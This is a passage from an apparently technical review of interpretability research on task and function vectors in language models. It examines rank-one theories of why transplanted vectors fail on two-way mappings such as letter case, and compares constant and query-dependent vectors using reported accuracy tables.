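| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | – | – | 83% | 73% |

Letter case is the clearest example. The vector works in either direction alone, and the model handles the mixed task perfectly with demonstrations, but the mixed vector is right only about half the time. It usually produces the right letter, but often in the wrong case. The "-ing" forms show a similar drop.

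The results for French and the past tense are weak evidence. Even with ten demonstrations, the model got only 54% and 52% of the mixed items right, so it may never have had a clear representation of the task to put into a vector.

The two exceptions, copying and antonyms, seem to match the two cases the proof allows. Copying leaves a word unchanged ($y = x$), and the researchers suggest that taking a word's antonym corresponds to reversing the word's vector ($y = -x$).

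A score near 50% could also have a simpler cause. The prompt that produces a task vector ends with a dummy query, and in a two-way task the dummy query determines the direction of the mapping. After "D →", the model should write a lower-case letter, so the hidden state at that arrow may contain "answer in lower case" instead of "change the case". Transplanting that state would then produce right answers for queries such as "E" and wrong answers for queries such as "e".

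The researchers drew the extraction prompts and the test queries independently, so the two would have had the same direction about half the time. This would explain the letter-case result without assuming any limit on what a vector can hold. It would also explain why antonyms are unaffected, because the instruction "give the opposite" is the same for both words in a pair. An easy way to check would be to compare accuracy when the dummy and real queries come from the same side of a pair with accuracy when they come from opposite sides.

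### Why the proof rules out too much

Taken literally, the rank-one argument also rules out success on the one-way tasks where function vectors work well. If every prediction lies along $Y\beta$, the model should give almost the same answer for Peru, Syria and South Africa, or at most two answers, one for each sign. But Todd and colleagues' capitals vector promoted different cities for different countries.

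The two exceptions do not fit the theory either, because the proof considers only one pair of words at a time. A rank-one matrix can reverse the vector for "hot", but it cannot also reverse the vector for "early" unless the two lie on the same line. Reversing many different vectors requires a matrix of high rank, and so does copying 26 different letters. A literal rank-one model would therefore fail at both tasks, but Llama 7B scored 73% and 98% on them.

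The theory has a related problem with ordinary demonstrations. Its prediction for a query is always a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, so a prompt that never mentions Lima could yield "Lima" only if Lima's vector happened to be close to a weighted sum of the vectors for other capitals. The regression model describes how a network could estimate a new matrix from examples, but it does not include facts learned in training.

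The researchers acknowledge that their analysis uses simplified models and may not capture the complexity of real models. The theory must therefore be extended before it can describe the tasks on which task vectors succeed.

### Adding the query back

One possible repair is to let the model keep the query and add the rank-one prediction to it:

$$\hat{y} = x + (X\beta \cdot x)\, Y\beta$$

This is realistic because transformer layers add to the hidden state. It also allows different answers for different countries, as in the theory of Bu and colleagues, provided the word vectors already link each country to its capital.

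However, this repair removes the proof that two-way tasks are impossible. Suppose the first number in a letter's vector is 1 for lower case and −1 for upper case, and the second number identifies the letter. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

changes the case of every letter and keeps its identity. It consists of the original query plus a rank-one change. So if the model keeps the query, rank alone does not explain why the letter-case vector failed.

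Blending the demonstrations before using them may be the bigger problem. If lowercase is 1 and uppercase is −1, the product of input and output is −1 for both "a → A" and "B → b". The average of these products is also −1, which correctly indicates that the case should change. But a blended demonstration averages the inputs and outputs before multiplying them. With equal numbers of each kind, both averages are 0, and so is their product. With a split of six to four, the product is only −0.04.

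This explanation fits the errors in letter case, since the blend would contain a letter on each side but almost no information about case. But it wrongly predicts that blending also cancels the difference for antonyms, because an ordinary antonym prompt already contains pairs in both directions, such as "hot → cold" and "low → high".

A second repair can handle antonyms by supposing that the model recognises the relation from the blended demonstration and then retrieves the answer from its weights. "Opposite" is a familiar relation, and it holds whichever word comes first. This change makes the theory a version of the selection account, because the vector no longer has to provide the mapping. The theory still adds the claim that the vector has the form of a demonstration, with an input part and an output part.

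This version also predicts that a vector will have about the same effect as one demonstration. The table makes a rough comparison using the researchers' results for Llama 13B. It gives average accuracy with a vector and no demonstrations, and with one to three demonstrations and no vector.

| Kind of task | Vector | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as capitals | 69% | 70% | 79% | 86% |
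| Letters and lists | 86% | 74% | 85% | 88% |
| Translation | 74% | 58% | 76% | 80% |
| Word forms and antonyms | 85% | 56% | 77% | 84% |
| Two-way tasks | 51% | 45% | 56% | 62% |

The vector works about as well as one demonstration on facts and about as well as three on word forms and antonyms. A blend of ten examples may well be better than a single real one, because one pair such as "put → put" can fit several tasks. But this explanation makes the prediction hard to refute, since the theory doesn't determine how much better the blend should be.

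The two-way results fit this version best. One ordinary demonstration shows only one direction, so a model that follows it should get about half the queries wrong. The vector does only slightly better. Pythia 12B scores 42.3% with the vector and 41.9% with one demonstration.

The failure is also consistent with the selection account. The model may have stored "to upper case" and "to lower case" as separate mappings and, when it has demonstrations, use the query to select between them. A single vector might then select only one mapping or a mixture of the two. Its accuracy would be near 50% in either case, so these results cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

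### Antonyms as offsets and as negation

Todd and colleagues' work and the single-example theory both use antonyms to rule out a simple kind of vector arithmetic, but they reach different conclusions. Todd and colleagues proved that a fixed offset cannot map words to their antonyms, and concluded that a function vector must trigger a more complex computation.

Negation is consistent with this proof. Turning $x$ into $-x$ means adding $-2x$, which differs for every word and so is not a fixed offset. Applying negation twice returns the original word, as antonyms require. Under both readings, then, a function vector cannot be a fixed offset, and the second offers negation as a possible alternative.

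However, full negation probably doesn't describe antonyms. "Hot" and "cold" are both adjectives about temperature, so it would make more sense to keep these shared features and reverse only the part of the vector that distinguishes the two words, as in the letter-case example. The regressions by Lee and Vijayan are compatible with partial reversal because they fit each direction separately.

The researchers infer negation from the accuracy on antonyms, but a model could reach that accuracy without negation. If it has learned which words are opposites, it could retrieve "cold" from "hot" whatever the angle between their vectors. Measuring that angle in the layers where transplants work would test for negation more directly.

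Jhingran uses the limit on single vectors to explain the weak antonym results in GPT-2. The negation reading also conflicts with this explanation, because in the single-example theory antonyms are one of the few two-way mappings to which the limit does not apply. The theory therefore does not predict those results.

### Cycles of more than two words

A pair of antonyms forms a cycle of two, and the days of the week form a cycle of seven. Todd and colleagues tested vectors for giving the next or previous item in a sequence. Their lists include days, months and letters, which wrap around, and numbers and Roman numerals, which do not.

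A fixed offset cannot produce such cycles, and neither can a rank-one matrix, which would place all seven days on one line through zero.

These longer cycles are also a problem for the first repair. If the model always adds some multiple of the same vector to the query, each day differs from the next only along that vector, so all seven lie on one line. The multiple depends linearly on the query, and a linear rule on a line can swap two points but cannot cycle through seven. The model would need a nonlinear rule or a stored list of days.

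Function vectors nevertheless improved accuracy on both tasks in GPT-J and three sizes of Llama 2. The GPT-J examples include the points where the sequence wraps around. With the previous-item vector, the model answered "Sunday" for "Monday" and "December" for "January". Without a vector, it answered "Tuesday" for "Monday" and repeated "January".

The previous-item results are more convincing than the next-item results, because GPT-J sometimes gives the next item without help, as it did for "Monday" and "seven". The evidence for wrap-around cases is limited to a few examples. The accuracy figures combine these cases with easier items, so a vector could score well overall and still fail at the end of a cycle.

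### Injecting several vectors

If the problem with two-way tasks is that one vector provides only one demonstration, several vectors should help. The researchers tested this with prompts that already contained one to four demonstrations. They replaced the hidden state at every arrow with a task vector from a separate prompt, and compared this with replacing only the hidden state at the last arrow.

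The gains were small. In Llama 13B with four demonstrations, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with five. Across all tasks, five vectors raised accuracy by about one point more than one vector did. In Pythia 12B, the advantage of five vectors over one on two-way tasks was also about one point, and some translation scores fell slightly.

The researchers attribute the small gain to the last arrow's position. It is the only arrow from which attention heads can attend to the whole prompt, so later layers rely on it most. The researchers cite the experiment in which Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector for a conflicting task at the last arrow, which made the model ignore its demonstrations.

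This is a reasonable explanation, but it weakens the link to the theory, in which every arrow counts as a demonstration and contributes equally. The experiment also doesn't cleanly test the rank-one limit, because the prompts contained real demonstrations, so even the single-vector condition gave the model more than one example. Each added vector came from a mixed prompt and could have had the same weakness as the first. A better test would use one vector for each direction, such as "to upper case" and "to lower case", in a prompt with no real demonstrations.

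### Constant vectors and vectors that depend on the query

Another way around the limit is to compute a different vector for each query. For letter case, such a method could produce one vector for "a" and another for "A". Kwon and colleagues compared constant and query-dependent vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. All three of their methods tried to predict how demonstrations change the hidden state at the final layer:

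| Method | Vector added to the hidden state $h$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $c$ | 55.7% |
| Linear | $Wh$ | 75.2% |
| Two-layer network | $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h)$ | 77.7% |

The constant $c$ is the average change over 256 queries. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the network learn nonlinear rules. Adding the constant vector lowered accuracy, which was 63.5% with no vector and 82.7% with demonstrations.

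Kwon and colleagues conclude that a query-dependent mapping is essential for approximating the effect of demonstrations. That conclusion holds for their method but does not extend to task vectors in general. They added the vectors at the final layer, where the model only has to turn the hidden state into scores for the possible answers:

$$W_U(h + c) = W_Uh + W_Uc$$

The added term $W_Uc$ is the same for every query, so it can make the model favour one label over another in general, but not "Lima" for Peru and "Damascus" for Syria. A vector added in a middle layer doesn't have this restriction, because later layers can combine it with the query.

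The comparison also tested text classification rather than word mappings. Its eight benchmarks included tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, identifying the topic of a news article and detecting hate speech. In Jhingran's comparison, which is closer to word mappings, a query-dependent method did better on word forms but worse on antonyms.

In the same Llama model, the constant vectors that Yang and colleagues trained outperformed demonstrations on average when added at the middle layer, but accuracy was generally lower when they were added at later layers. Yang and colleagues trained on correct answers, which Kwon and colleagues did not, so the layer probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

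Yang and colleagues also studied how later layers use such a vector. Attention heads transform it, and when they reconstructed only these transformed versions and added them to the hidden state, they recovered much of the vector's benefit. Removing the most important 10% of heads reduced accuracy far more than removing a random 10%.

A further test approximated all the later layers with a single matrix, so that a given vector had the same effect on the final hidden state for every query. Vectors built from this approximation worked about as well as the originals at most layers. This might suggest that later layers do not need to combine the vector with the query.

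However, that test used only film reviews with two possible answers. A constant effect can succeed on it by making both "positive" and "negative" more likely than other words, while the information the model already has about the review determines which of the two it outputs. This isn't enough for capitals, because the vector has to promote a different city for each country.

None of these studies tested query-dependent vectors on two-way tasks. If such vectors worked on letter case, that would show that the model can perform the swap when the vector includes the right direction of the mapping for each query. It would not show why a constant vector fails. The cause could be that the vector is a blended demonstration, that it selects only one of two stored mappings, or that the prompt it came from contained a dummy query.
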